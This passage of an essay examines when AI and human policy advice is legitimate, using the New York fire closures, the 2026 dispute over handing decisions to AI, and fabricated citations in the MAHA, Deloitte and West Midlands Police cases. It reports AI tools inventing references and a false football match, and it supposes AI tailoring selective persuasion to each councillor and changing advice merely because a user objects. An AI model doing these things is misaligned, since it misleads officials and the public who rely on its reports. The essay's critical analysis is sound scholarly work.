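7. Nobody can collect every counterargument, so any justification is provisional.

On this theory, decision support is legitimate if somebody produces a provisional justification that meets both conditions. *A formal framework for deliberated judgment* (Cailloux and Meinard, 2018) develops a related idea mathematically. It bases the help a person gets with a decision on the judgement that person reaches in light of arguments and counterarguments. Such a judgement lies somewhere between perceived and deserved legitimacy, because it is still the person's own but has to be more than a first impression.

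Meinard and Tsoukiàs claim that their theory encompasses the others they review. This seems too strong. Someone who equates legitimacy with legality would call a decision made by the rules legitimate even if its defenders convince nobody, which contradicts the theory's effectiveness condition. The theory is better understood as an alternative to the others that includes some of their ideas.

### Why persuasion is not enough

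Meinard and Tsoukiàs add the truthfulness condition because they think advice needs to do more than convince people to be legitimate. If convincing people were enough, the most manipulative adviser would be the most legitimate, which they call absurd.

The problem is worse with a persuasive AI system. A consultant usually writes one report, which all sides can read and attack. An AI system could write a separate case for each councillor, stressing flood damage to one and the cost of delay to another. Every sentence might be true and every councillor convinced, but each would have missed the objections that troubled the others. The advice would meet the effectiveness condition but fail the truthfulness condition.

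An AI system could also produce a hundred counterarguments in a few minutes, so one part of the truthfulness condition takes little effort to meet. But the same system would be choosing and answering the objections, and it could easily choose weak ones. Meinard and Tsoukiàs want advisers to ask outsiders partly because outsiders notice things that people inside a process leave out. They also concede that a justification that answers every objection may become too long and convoluted to follow. Working hard on truthfulness can therefore make an adviser less effective, especially with software that can write without limit.

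### New York's fire stations

Meinard and Tsoukiàs illustrate the difference between a valid model and a legitimate one with a study of New York's fire stations. In 1968 the city and RAND set up a joint research institute, and the fire department was one of its first clients. Annual alarms had risen from 116,000 in 1963 to 227,000 in 1968, while the department's resources had hardly grown. Kolesar, who worked on the project, recounts its history with Green in *Improving Emergency Responsiveness with Management Science* (2004). The analysts rode to fires, slept in firehouses and spent months cleaning up the department's records.

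Much of their advice relied on a simple law. The average distance a fire engine travels in a region is roughly proportional to

√(area ÷ number of available companies)

If two districts have the same area, but one has 16 companies and the other has 4, closing one company raises the average response distance by about 3% in the first and 15% in the second. An analyst who wants to increase that average as little as possible will therefore tend to close companies where they are close together.

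RAND's analysts knew that the choice of aim was not a technical one. *An Approach to Solving Municipal Emergency Service Deployment Problems* (Walker, 1974) describes a hypothetical city with ten fire companies and two regions of equal size, one of which has far more fires. Minimising the total response time to all fires would require eight companies in the region with more fires and two in the other. Giving both regions the same average response time would require five in each. Walker told the institute's trustees that there was no single correct answer, and that questions of fairness and effectiveness depended strongly on local values.

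Seven months later, the city's lawyers used the institute's work to defend the closure of eight fire companies. In *Towns v. Beame* (1974), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York refused to stop the closures. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that seven of the eight areas had mainly minority residents, but still found that the city had chosen the companies solely from "neutral, non-racial, scientific and empirical data". He had to rule on racial discrimination, and said it was not the court's job to assess the wisdom of the cuts. But a reader of the judgment could easily conclude that the data alone determined which companies closed, when the selection also depended on somebody's earlier decision to compare response times between areas with similar fire hazards.

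The people affected had little time to object. The fire commissioner announced the closures on 27 November and scheduled them for 14 December, and the hearing took place on the two days before. The passages the judge quoted from the commissioner's affidavit mention consultation with borough commanders and senior officers, but none with residents.

Deborah and Roderick Wallace later argued that the city should have measured deaths, injuries and property damage instead of modelled travel time. Residents might well have made the same argument at the time. The Wallaces found that the cuts generally fell on areas with many fires, according to Thomson's (2012) summary of their work in the magazine *Fire Engineering*. Thomson explains that a city with money puts companies where fires are common, which shortens response times there. When money runs out, those short response times make the same areas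 look well supplied.

People still disagree about how much harm the closures did. Penguin Random House's summary of *The Fires*, by the journalist Joe Flood, attributes fires that displaced more than 600,000 people to the withdrawal of fire protection from poor areas, guided by RAND's model. In *Instances of Errors, Misrepresentations, Speculation and Analytic Deficiencies*, Wolfe defends the fire chief and argues that Flood never connects particular closures to the destruction. The fires also had other causes, including arson and the abandonment of buildings.

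Meinard and Tsoukiàs write that political and union opposition drastically reduced the effect of the study, but the history they cite supports this only in part. The firefighters' union did defeat plans to match the number of companies on duty to the busiest hours. But the city had still closed 24 company locations by 1978, and according to Green and Kolesar, the strength of the analysis helped defeat the lawsuits against the closures. The case is therefore better evidence of a more worrying possibility, that officials can use advice and defend it successfully in court when many of the people it leaves worse off have never accepted it.

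### Who must be convinced, and for how long should the adviser search?

An adviser could try to convince only the decision maker, everyone the decision affects, or everyone with an opinion about it. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that a justification should be acceptable to all "reasonable" citizens. David Estlund objected that many different groups could claim to be the reasonable ones, and Meinard and Tsoukiàs accept his criticism. They argue that searching for counterarguments solves the problem, because if the adviser searches thoroughly and answers every objection effectively, the justification will "by definition be convincing to all".

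Under that definition, an answer is effective only if it convinces somebody, so the adviser still has to know whose judgment counts. A budget officer and a tenant in the Bronx could hear the same defence of response times and reach opposite conclusions. Representatives make this harder, because a residents' association may accept a plan that most residents reject. Meinard and Tsoukiàs raise this problem and leave it to future research.

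They also consider the complaint that an adviser might look for objections for five minutes and call it an active search. They answer that there are infinitely many counterarguments, so the adviser should aim for the best locally achievable justification and accept that a new objection may overturn it. This is a sensible warning against claims of finality, but it is much less useful to an official who must decide by Saturday, because it gives no way to tell a sufficient search from a token one. The official would need a rule from elsewhere, such as searching longer when the decision is hard to reverse.

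A similar gap appears when advice relies on earlier work, because Meinard and Tsoukiàs do not say how much of that work an adviser must justify. Every adviser uses data, software and publications that other people produced, and nobody can justify all of it, down to the foundations of mathematics. The question is harder for an AI system because its training draws on a vast number of texts, and a user can rarely trace which of them shaped a recommendation.

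### Lasting moral disagreement

The hardest case for the theory is a dispute in which people understand each other perfectly and still disagree. Meinard and Tsoukiàs hope that disagreement will lead advisers to new justifications that depend less on any one ethical view. This sometimes works. For example, homeowners and swimmers might both accept a plan to buy land now and build the wall only if the sea rises past an agreed level. But Meinard and Tsoukiàs explicitly set aside the question of whether an adviser can always justify a policy to everyone concerned, and there is little reason to think an adviser can. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, notes that agreeing on precise definitions does not usually reduce people's uncertainty about their own values, and it seems even less likely to reconcile people who are certain of their values and disagree.

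Meinard and Tsoukiàs discuss COMPAS, a tool that gives some American judges risk scores for defendants and that critics accuse of racial discrimination. Fairness has several formal definitions, many of them incompatible, so Meinard and Tsoukiàs instead object that somebody imposed one definition without discussing or justifying it. This is a real fault, and an open debate would correct it. But the court would still have to choose a definition afterward, and the people who preferred another might remain unconvinced.

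If an adviser must convince everyone that the recommendation is right, very little advice on contested decisions will ever be legitimate. If the adviser need only convince them that it was produced properly, a swimmer who loses the argument about the beach could still call the advice legitimate. The definition offered by Meinard and Tsoukiàs fits this weaker reading, because it applies to the adviser's whole intervention and not just to its conclusion. But it still gives a veto to anyone who refuses to be convinced, including people with an interest in blocking the decision. It would be more workable to treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and to ask whether people on each side can find their own main objection fairly stated and answered in the advice.

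### When advice becomes the decision

An official who may reject recommendations but never does has only formal control. A low rejection rate does not prove that control is only formal, because the advice may be good, or the adviser may have learned what officials will accept. A low rate is more worrying if officials lack the time to examine the advice, or if they expect blame for departing from it but not for following it.

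In Yonkers, New York, RAND's analysts showed officials that moving one fire engine would cut the longest response time in its region from five and a half minutes to four and a half, but would make other fire companies busier. The fire department and the budget director weighed both effects before accepting the proposal, and they could have refused it.

It is harder to say who decided in New York City. Wolfe insists that RAND "was not in the room when the decisions were made". Green and Kolesar agree that other considerations, some openly political, played a part, but they call the models influential. Both accounts can be true, because advisers who choose the measure can narrow the options considerably before the decision-makers meet.

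If officials nearly always follow an AI system's advice, it makes sense to hold the advice to the same standards as decisions. For example, somebody should be accountable for it, and people it harms should be able to appeal. Otherwise a government could avoid these duties by calling the system an adviser.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should ever give AI the power to decide. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, believe humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in February that society would want to leave decisions to AI where lives or safety were at stake.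 He also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Neither named Anthropic. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Mills that Amodei had often advocated human control of AI, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

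Amodei rejected the Axios report the same day. According to Castro's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Axios stood by its story. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks. In Mills's *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026), Amodei accuses rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products.

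The two sides of the argument rest on different theories of legitimacy. Mills describes a view, which she attributes to Amodei and others, that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational once AI can demonstrably protect people better than any person can. On this view, legitimacy depends on a decision's output. Amodei gives priority to the process, replying that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security".

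Amodei also distinguished AI that governs society, which he opposes, from AI that completes a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Policy advice can fall into both categories. A system that analyses a tax bill and recommends amendments is completing a task. If ministers adopt almost all of its amendments without examining them, it is also doing part of the governing, although nobody has formally given it any power. A promise to keep humans in charge does not settle this case, because the ministers are still officially in charge.

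## Applying the framework to AI output

When ministers adopt an AI system's amendments to a tax bill, few taxpayers can check the analysis. They will judge it by asking who took part, how those people worked and which institution backs the result. These questions have familiar kinds of answers when a panel of economists wrote the advice, but when an AI system wrote it, the answers may be missing or much less informative.

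### Credibility and fluent text

A long report with full references used to be some evidence that somebody had done the reading, because a convincing fake took a lot of work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all reports are careful, and that 90% of careful reports and 20% of careless ones have complete, well-formatted references. A reader who sees such references can raise her estimate that the report is careful from 50% to 82%:

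(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

If software lets 90% of careless authors produce references that look just as good, her estimate should stay at 50%. The same is true of correct technical vocabulary and a confident tone. This can happen even if AI analysis is no less accurate, because readers find it harder to tell excellent work from worthless work by its appearance.

AI can also gain some authority from being seen as objective. Billi and Labraña accept this in *Is AI a functional equivalent to expertise in organizations and decision-making?* (2025), but they argue that this authority fails in open conflicts, where people want advice to take account of their differing views. They also argue that it may be undeserved, because a system can absorb the biases in its data.

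### Salience and cheap tailoring

Of the three attributes, salience is probably the easiest for AI to improve. A consultant who has written a national report on flooding can't realistically rewrite it for two hundred towns, but software could do so in an afternoon and include each town's street names, budget and next council meeting. Some of this gain is real, since the water officials whom Dunn and Laing interviewed wanted advice that was applicable, timely and accessible, and AI can help with all three. Billi and Labraña add that AI could explain technical matters to people outside their own fields, who would then be better able to argue with experts and with each other.

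But a text can mention a town on every page and still be irrelevant to the town's choices. If all two hundred versions use the same national average for storm height, the street names add nothing to the analysis, though they may well convince a council that someone has studied its coast.

Tailoring advice can also hide how the question was chosen. *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance* (Machen and Pearce, 2025) describes how the technology company Cognizant promotes generative AI for work with expert advice. The company's list of uses runs from framing the problem and setting priorities, through data collection, analysis and interpretation, to making recommendations. A town that uses AI for all of these could receive a precise, timely answer to a question that nobody in the town had chosen.

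### Legitimacy and points of entry

Machen and Pearce warn that if governments rely too heavily on AI in climate policy, fewer options will reach public debate, fewer kinds of experts and citizens will contribute, and it will be harder to say who is responsible.

Software that searches for "Pareto-optimal" policies can hide options from the people deciding. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other option does better on one aim without doing worse on another. In the coastal town, under high sea-level rise, the wall costs 70 million and destroys the beach, the buyout costs 80 million and saves it, and waiting costs 130 million and saves it. The software can discard waiting, because the buyout also saves the beach and costs less. It cannot choose between the wall and the buyout until somebody decides whether the beach is worth more than 10 million. If that judgment is hidden in the system's settings,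 the council will see one recommendation without seeing that there was a choice to make.

Machen and Pearce call such weightings "profoundly political" and object that the public cannot debate them when they are hidden. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe's idea of agonism, a struggle between opponents who recognise each other's positions as legitimate. On this view, presenting a single optimal answer removes a conflict that democracy needs.

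Machen and Pearce also worry that AI hides the "points of intervention" in a decision. A resident who dislikes a human panel's work can object to its terms of reference, ask for a seat or question its chair at a hearing. An AI system's answer may depend on its training, the wording of a prompt and the documents an official uploaded. The resident may not know which of these mattered or whom to ask about them. People can now ask a chatbot their own questions about climate science, but Machen and Pearce point out that this gives them no part in the science or the decision.

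Their example of what can follow is from the UK in 2020, when the government cancelled school-leaving exams because of COVID-19 and used a predictive model to calculate grades. Students had no effective way to object until they had their results. They then protested in the streets, and the government abandoned the grades. The model was much simpler than a modern AI system, and it issued grades rather than advice, so the case shows the danger of a closed process more than any special danger of AI.

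The remaining worry is responsibility. When a government takes emergency powers, people know who holds them, and the powers are supposed to end. Machen and Pearce fear that officials could cite urgency to bring AI into everyday climate policy, with no single person answerable and no end date.

Much of Machen and Pearce's evidence comes from older AI systems, and some of it fits current ones poorly. They argue that AI needs quantified data and so displaces knowledge such as a farmer's understanding of her land. This claim is now too broad, because language models can read letters and interview transcripts, but it still applies to knowledge that nobody has written down. They argue for a "bounded" use of AI in climate policy, as one source of knowledge among many, rather than a ban.

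### Expertise as a social position

Billi and Labraña start from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's theory of organisations, which treats them as systems that exist by producing decisions. An organisation faces more possibilities than it can consider, and expertise makes them manageable in three ways:

- In the factual dimension, experts settle what kind of problem the organisation has and which facts matter.
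- In the temporal dimension, they connect a decision now with experience and with plans for an uncertain future.
- In the social dimension, they hold a recognised authority, so others know whose judgement counts and who is responsible.

Billi and Labraña ask whether AI is a "functional equivalent" of expertise, meaning something different that does the same job, and conclude that it is only a partial one. They rate it highly for speed and for handling large amounts of data, but doubt that it can adapt to unfamiliar contexts or anticipate new conditions. Progress since early 2025 has weakened these doubts.

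Billi and Labraña also make a social argument: people grant experts authority partly because experts belong to professions that train them, certify them and can hold them responsible. An AI system has no such position, however good its answers are. Billi and Labraña also think that human experts reveal the limits of their knowledge as they give advice, while AI obscures its own limits. They conclude that AI is "both an extremely knowledgeable specialist and a stupid advisor".

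Billi and Labraña make an exception for well-structured settings with many similar decisions, where AI may gain a degree of "functional legitimacy", especially if people validate its results, make its workings transparent and oversee it effectively. Sorting routine applications might qualify. For problems that would not, such as a dispute over who loses their home to the sea, they recommend combining AI with human experts who stay in charge.

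### The argument from lost proxies

These concerns suggest a stronger argument than either paper makes, with the conclusion that AI advice on a contested decision cannot be legitimate at all:

1. Most people affected by a contested decision cannot check the analysis behind it.
2. They therefore have to judge it by who took part, by what process, and which institution stands behind it.
3. When an AI system produces the analysis, no qualified person has done the work, outsiders cannot enter the process, and the system cannot answer for the result.
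4. The usual proxies are therefore missing, or tell people nothing.
5. Without a direct check or a useful proxy, people have no good reason to believe that the process was fair.
6. Advice is legitimate only if the people affected have good reason to believe that its process was fair.
7. AI advice on a contested decision therefore cannot be legitimate.

The argument concerns deserved legitimacy. People might happily accept AI advice, but on this account they would have no good grounds for doing so.

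Three official documents from 2025 provide some evidence about the proxies. They show what can happen when false text, some of it demonstrably from AI, reaches readers under the name of a government, a consulting firm or a police force. People appear to have written much of each document, so none was clearly AI advice in the full sense.

### The "Make America Healthy Again" report

In May 2025 a US commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on chronic illness in children. It cited more than 500 sources, but NOTUS's *The MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don't Exist* reported that seven of them did not appear to exist. Reporters found this out partly by asking the people named as authors. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes studies adolescents' mental health but had not written the paper attributed to her. Tuquero (2025),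 in *How fake citations appeared in RFK Jr.'s MAHA report*, instead counted four nonexistent papers and three real ones that the report misrepresented. The false references had the correct format, named reputable journals and included realistic identification codes.

The evidence that AI was used in the MAHA report is strong but indirect. The Daily Herald's *White House MAHA Report may have garbled science by using AI*, a reprint from The Washington Post, reports that some web addresses in the references contained a tag associated with OpenAI's software. Somebody very probably used such a tool to collect sources, but the tag does not show that AI wrote the report's arguments. The White House had not confirmed any use of AI by 30 May, according to KFF Health News' *MAHA Report Review Finds Erroneous, Made Up References; AI Use Suspected* (2025).

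The White House blamed "formatting issues" and said that the substance was unaffected, which was only partly true. The corrected report kept some claims and cited a real source for them. For instance, the original said that 20% to 25% of adolescents had symptoms of anxiety, and the replacement source gave 21%. But the original also claimed overprescription in 25% to 40% of mild asthma cases, citing a paper that its supposed first author, Harold Farber, denied writing. Farber told NOTUS that the claim overgeneralised from his real research, which covered one insurance programme in Texas. The corrected report dropped the asthma figures.

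The MAHA report failed mainly on credibility, but the commission also gave outsiders reason to doubt its legitimacy. Seitz (2025) noted in *MAHA report with non-existent sources had 'formatting issues,' White House says* that Kennedy refused to give details about who had written the report. In June, House Oversight Democrats (2025) had to ask the health department for the drafts and the extent of any AI use.

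### Deloitte's report on welfare compliance

The Australian government hired Deloitte, a consulting firm, for about A$440,000 to review the computer system behind its welfare compliance rules. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) describes three nonexistent academic references in Deloitte's report and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. The corrected version removed more than a dozen false references and footnotes.

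In this case the use of AI is certain. Accounting Times reports that Deloitte confirmed using tools based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the employment department had licensed and hosted. A document from Australia's Department of Finance records that Deloitte and the employment department had discussed opportunities to use generative AI. Deloitte's confirmation that it used AI is not quite an admission that AI caused the errors, but invented references are typical of such tools.

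A welfare academic noticed the errors and told a journalist. Emails from the department show that Rishniw, one of its deputy secretaries, then asked for a response the same day. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte later refunded more than A$97,000, about 22% of the contract's original value. It also sent the department a formal letter of apology.

The department said that the recommendations had not changed. That may be a fair defence, because Deloitte had also examined the computer system, and its conclusions could rest on that work. But a reader who cannot inspect the system has to trust the firm that supplied the false quotation. The report lost credibility, and the name of a large professional firm, which most readers would have used as a proxy for credibility, proved unreliable. The known errors are weak evidence about legitimacy, which would depend on matters such as whether people on welfare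 had any say in the review.

The corrections were hard to follow. DEWR's web page for the report, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), described the September 2025 changes as "a small number of corrections". DEWR replaced the report again in February 2026.

### Police evidence on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters

In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, advised Aston Villa football club to give no tickets to supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv for a match in November. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban. A police report to the group referred to an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham United that never took place.

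The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told a parliamentary committee that the mistake came from "social media scraping", and later that his force did not use AI. He then wrote to correct himself, because the false match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) concludes that he did not intentionally mislead the committee. Evidence from the force suggested that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff did not tell him about it at first.

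*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary, states that the group advised the ban on 16 October and that the invented match appeared in a report for its meeting on 24 October. The invented match therefore did not cause the ban. The later meeting still mattered, because the group's chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration" of the question. The committee also found that a police letter of 10 October, before the ban, contained some information from an AI search about disorder at a Maccabi Tel Aviv match in Amsterdam.

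AI was only one source of error. Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October and traces only the false match to Copilot. According to the report, Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river, but Dutch police told the inspectors that somebody had thrown one Maccabi supporter into a canal. Cooke concludes that confirmation bias affected the police's assessment. Copilot may have supplied convenient falsehoods, but officers accepted them without proper checks, and the advisory group did not challenge them enough.

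Credibility and legitimacy both failed, and people caused most of the legitimacy failure. Officers told the advisory group that Jewish community groups were among those with concerns, but they did not consult representatives of the local Jewish community until after they had recommended the ban. The Home Affairs Committee thinks the police missed a chance to hear views that might have contradicted their own. The investigation of individuals is unfinished. In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member, who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings.

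Outsiders exposed errors in all three documents, largely because anyone can look up a journal issue or a football result. An unfair weighting or a missing option can't be looked up in the same way, so these cases provide little evidence of how often AI distorts the parts of advice that are hardest to check. They also involve tools from 2025 or earlier, and newer tools may invent fewer references.

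### Replies to the argument

**Human advice is opaque too.** An experienced official may be unable to explain why a plan feels wrong, and a consultant may conceal her reasons. Billi and Labraña concede that AI resembles human intuition in this respect. But they argue that people can use someone's training and experience to predict what that person is likely to judge well, and that nobody can yet do this reliably for AI, which may not even perform the same way each time.

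A tester can put the same thousand questions to a fixed version of a model, which no human expert would tolerate. But good results on questions with known answers may not carry over to contested policy, for models or for people. Opacity alone therefore cannot disqualify AI advice unless it also disqualifies much human advice. The more important difference is that a committee could summon Guildford, question him twice and demand a correction, but could not usefully have summoned Copilot.

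**AI work can leave fuller records.** An office can save every prompt, source, draft and model version. Human records are often much worse. The only officer who took notes at a key meeting with Dutch police wrote them by hand, turned them into an email and threw the originals away, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch officers had said.

A fuller record helps only if somebody keeps it and admits that it exists. Parliament learned that Copilot was involved only after two hearings and a letter. A saved exchange shows what an official asked and what the system replied, but not why the system gave that reply or what the official would have done with a different one. Good records can still show outsiders where they might have intervened, so the claim that outsiders can never enter the process is too strong.

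**An accountable institution can adopt the output.** Ministers already sign documents that junior officials wrote, and people don't generally consider those documents illegitimate. If a department checks an AI system's analysis and publishes it as its own, the department is answerable for it.

This is the most damaging reply to the argument, because the institution that adopts the output is accountable for it, so the system doesn't have to be. Deloitte gave back part of its fee, which no model could do. But an institution's name is a useful proxy only if the institution has done some checking, and in all three cases false claims got through. Adoption also improves accountability more than fairness. The swimmer in the coastal town has somebody to blame for leaving out the beach, but she still has no chance to add it.

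The argument therefore does not prove that AI advice can never be legitimate. It holds only if the old proxies always disappear and people can find no new grounds for trust, but records and accountable institutions can preserve some of those proxies. The argument still supports the more modest conclusion that AI advice does not deserve trust merely because it looks like expert work or carries a respected name.

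### Four possible substitutes

New grounds for trust would have to serve some of the same purposes as the proxies. One way to find them is to identify what people inferred from each proxy and what feature of the advice could let them infer something similar.

| What people used to rely on | Why it is weaker with AI | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| An expert who risks her reputation by clinging to a mistake | A system has no professional reputation to lose | Revisability: the advice says what would change it, and any change leaves a visible record |
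| Rival experts who question each other | Fluent text can hide assumptions and weightings | Debatability: opponents can find and attack each assumption, value weight and omitted option |
| A list of the people who took part | A system can produce the analysis with no stakeholders involved | Co-production: affected people and experts jointly shape the question and the analysis |
| A known institution with experience of the place | One model can advise every town in the same style | Locality: the advice fits the place, uses knowledge held there and answers to its institutions |

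These four properties are a working set drawn from several literatures, not an established standard. Revisability comes mainly from Meinard and Tsoukiàs's view that any justification is provisional. Co-production and locality draw on sustainability science, including the Nebraska aquifer models that farmers helped shape.

Machen and Pearce offer the nearest equivalent for AI, but their principles only partly match the set. They want expert and public debate about AI's findings and within the process that produces them, which supports debatability and co-production. They also want governments to value knowledge that is hard to quantify, much of which is local. Their call for "domain-specific" applications concerns subject matter more than place, and they propose nothing that closely matches revisability.

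Nobody has shown that the four criteria are sufficient, or that each is necessary. They overlap, since residents who help frame a question will often supply local knowledge too. Accuracy is not among them, so advice could meet all four and still be wrong. One could reasonably add independence from commercial interests, which matters when a few companies supply the models.

The substitutes can also be faked, as the proxies can, because software can write a convincing list of "conditions that would change this advice" as easily as it can invent a reference. People can also make false claims about participation, as the police did when they told the advisory group about the concerns of Jewish community groups. A reader would need evidence that people had actually challenged the advice or helped to produce it, such as an earlier version that changed after an objection, or residents' confirmation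 that they helped to set the question.

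## Whether the advice can be revised

In the coastal town's first table, the wall has the smallest maximum regret. An adviser who recommends it can work out what would overturn the recommendation. Waiting becomes the better choice if the council values the beach at more than 10 million. It also becomes better if new estimates lower the cost of waiting under high sea-level rise from 130 million to below 110 million, because its maximum regret then falls below the wall's 40 million.

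Advice is revisable if it states conditions like these, its producers change it when someone shows that a condition holds, and they keep a record of the change that outsiders can read. A swimmer who thinks the beach is worth 15 million then knows what she has to argue, which she wouldn't know if the adviser had written only "build the wall".

### Changes without reasons

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce "build the wall" on one run and "wait" on the next. Repeating the question is useful because it can show that a recommendation is shaky, for example if it appears in only six runs out of ten. But this doesn't revise the advice, and an official who dislikes the first answer can keep asking until the model gives a preferred one.

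Suppliers also replace their models, sometimes without telling users. If the town consults the same service in January and June and gets different advice, the reason could be six months of new tide readings or a new version of the software. The town can tell which only if it recorded the version it used and can still run the old question on that version.

A system may also change its advice just because a user objects. This is the easiest change to mistake for revision, because it follows an objection and often comes with an apology and new arguments.

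### Repeated exchange

The credibility, salience and legitimacy framework mostly describes what an audience thinks at one moment. In *Adding ‘iterativity’ to the credibility, relevance, legitimacy*, Sarkki, Tinch and colleagues (2015) propose a further attribute, iterativity, because a body can work hard on the original three and still have no influence. By this they mean continuous exchange, in several directions, between science, policy and society. Using cases from biodiversity policy, they identify 14 features that help explain how well such bodies do.

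An earlier handbook by several of the same researchers, *Effective interfaces between science, policy and society* (Young, Watt and van den Hove, 2013), argues that keeping the same people, funding and procedures builds trust and lets knowledge accumulate. People may also need to hear a message several times, in different ways, before they act on it. The handbook concedes that iterativity is not completely independent of credibility, salience and legitimacy, because it helps determine how they develop. Iterativity therefore looks more like a cause of the other three than a fourth attribute.

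Iterativity differs from revisability because it describes a relationship between people rather than the advice itself. A council could meet its advisers every month for years without either side changing its mind. Regular meetings do at least give people chances to object and to find out what happened to earlier objections.

### The Himalayan glacier error

In 2007, the IPCC published an incorrect projection about Himalayan glaciers, even though reviewers had questioned it before publication. The chapter on Asia said the glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The next sentence contradicted this by saying their area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. The chapter cited a report by the conservation group WWF. The claim rested on news reports, not peer-reviewed studies, according to MIT Technology Review's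 *Climate change authority admits mistake* (2010).

The United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. The council's *Climate change assessments* (2010) traces the mistake through the reviewers' comments and the writing team's replies, all of which the IPCC had kept. Six experts read the first draft of the section and criticised nothing. On the second draft, David Saltz of Ben Gurion University wrote: "100,000? You just said it will disappear." The team's note on this comment reads "Missed to clarify this one".

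Hayley Fowler of Newcastle University cited research suggesting that some large glaciers in the western Himalaya were growing. The team replied that it could not get hold of the papers and would consider them for the final version. The Indian government, commenting on the summary for policymakers, asked the team to add a reference for the claim or remove it. The team cut and reworded that part of the summary but left the claim in the chapter.

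The InterAcademy Council blamed both the authors and the review editors, whose job was to see that authors dealt with comments properly. Drafts of the whole assessment drew 90,000 comments, and authors had to document a reply to every one. The Council recommended that editors pick out the most significant issues and that authors answer those in detail.

The IPCC (2010) admitted on 20 January 2010 that the paragraph relied on "poorly substantiated estimates". Its bureau discussed a procedure for correcting errors that May, before the Council had reported, according to a paper that the IPCC (2010) prepared for its October meeting. The version adopted by the IPCC (2011) works roughly as follows:

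1. Somebody reports a possible error to the IPCC's secretariat, which logs it and passes it to the current heads of the relevant working group.
2. The heads and their bureau decide whether to act. Unless they agree to dismiss the claim, they consult the chapter's authors.
3. If the authors accept that there is an error, they normally draft a correction. If they do not, a small review group examines the text and has two months to respond.
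4. If the disagreement continues, the IPCC's chair appoints at least three experts who did not write or oversee the assessment.
5. If agreement still proves impossible, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum", which describes the claimed error and explains that the question must wait for a later assessment.

The last step is unusual and rather admirable because it lets an institution built on consensus publish a disagreement about its own work. The IPCC's *Errata* page lists the corrections with their dates, including a set for a 1995 report that the panel updated in 2012. But the log of complaints is internal, so outsiders can't see which corrections the IPCC refused.

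The IPCC's procedure for correcting errors covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had. An IPCC fact sheet (2024) explains that nobody can use it to add knowledge that appeared after a report's cut-off date. A scientist whose new measurements contradict a finding has to wait for the next assessment.

### A living guideline

Doctors treating COVID-19 could not wait years for the next edition of a treatment guideline, so the World Health Organization published a "living guideline" on drugs for the disease. A panel updated individual recommendations as trial results came out.

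The World Health Organization's advice on the antiviral drug remdesivir for covid-19 changed more than once. In November 2020 its guideline panel conditionally recommended against giving the drug to hospital patients, because trials had not shown that it saved lives. The panel added that this did not prove the drug useless, and it supported further trials. In April 2022, after a trial found that early treatment kept people out of hospital, the panel conditionally recommended remdesivir for patients with milder illness who were at the highest risk of admission. That September it extended the conditional recommendation to severely ill patients but still advised against the drug for the critically ill.

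By supporting more trials, the panel in effect told readers what could change its mind. A doctor comparing the versions could also see which patients each change affected. This is easier in medicine than in most policy areas, because researchers can count outcomes such as hospital admissions in a trial. A living guideline is therefore a better model for updating evidence than for settling conflicts over values, such as how much a town should care about its beach, which no trial can establish.

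### Thirteen scientists and an AI assistant

Buck and colleagues studied whether AI could help with an assessment like the IPCC's. Over five weeks in November and December 2025, thirteen climate scientists used an assistant built on Google's Gemini models to assess the stability of the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), a system of currents that carries heat through the Atlantic. Researchers disagree about how close the AMOC is to a tipping point. The scientists had long experience of leading such assessments, though only a minority had published on the AMOC. They co-wrote the paper with staff of Google DeepMind.

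The assistant wrote an outline, which the scientists revised. It expanded their outline into a full draft using a collection of about 1,660 papers, and groups of scientists then reworked each section. The assistant merged the sections, and four scientists made a last pass. The work went through 104 versions and took about 46.5 logged hours. Most participants who gave an estimate thought the job would take 100 to 200 hours without AI, but no comparison group did it without AI. The reworked sections drew on 79 papers, up from 26 in the assistant's draft, and the final report cited 67.

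To measure the contributions, the researchers matched sentences in the assistant's full draft with sentences in the final report. Of the draft's 131 sentences, 123 (93.9%) had a counterpart in the final report. Of the final report's 288 sentences, 168 (58.3%) had no counterpart in the draft, and Buck and colleagues credit these to the scientists.

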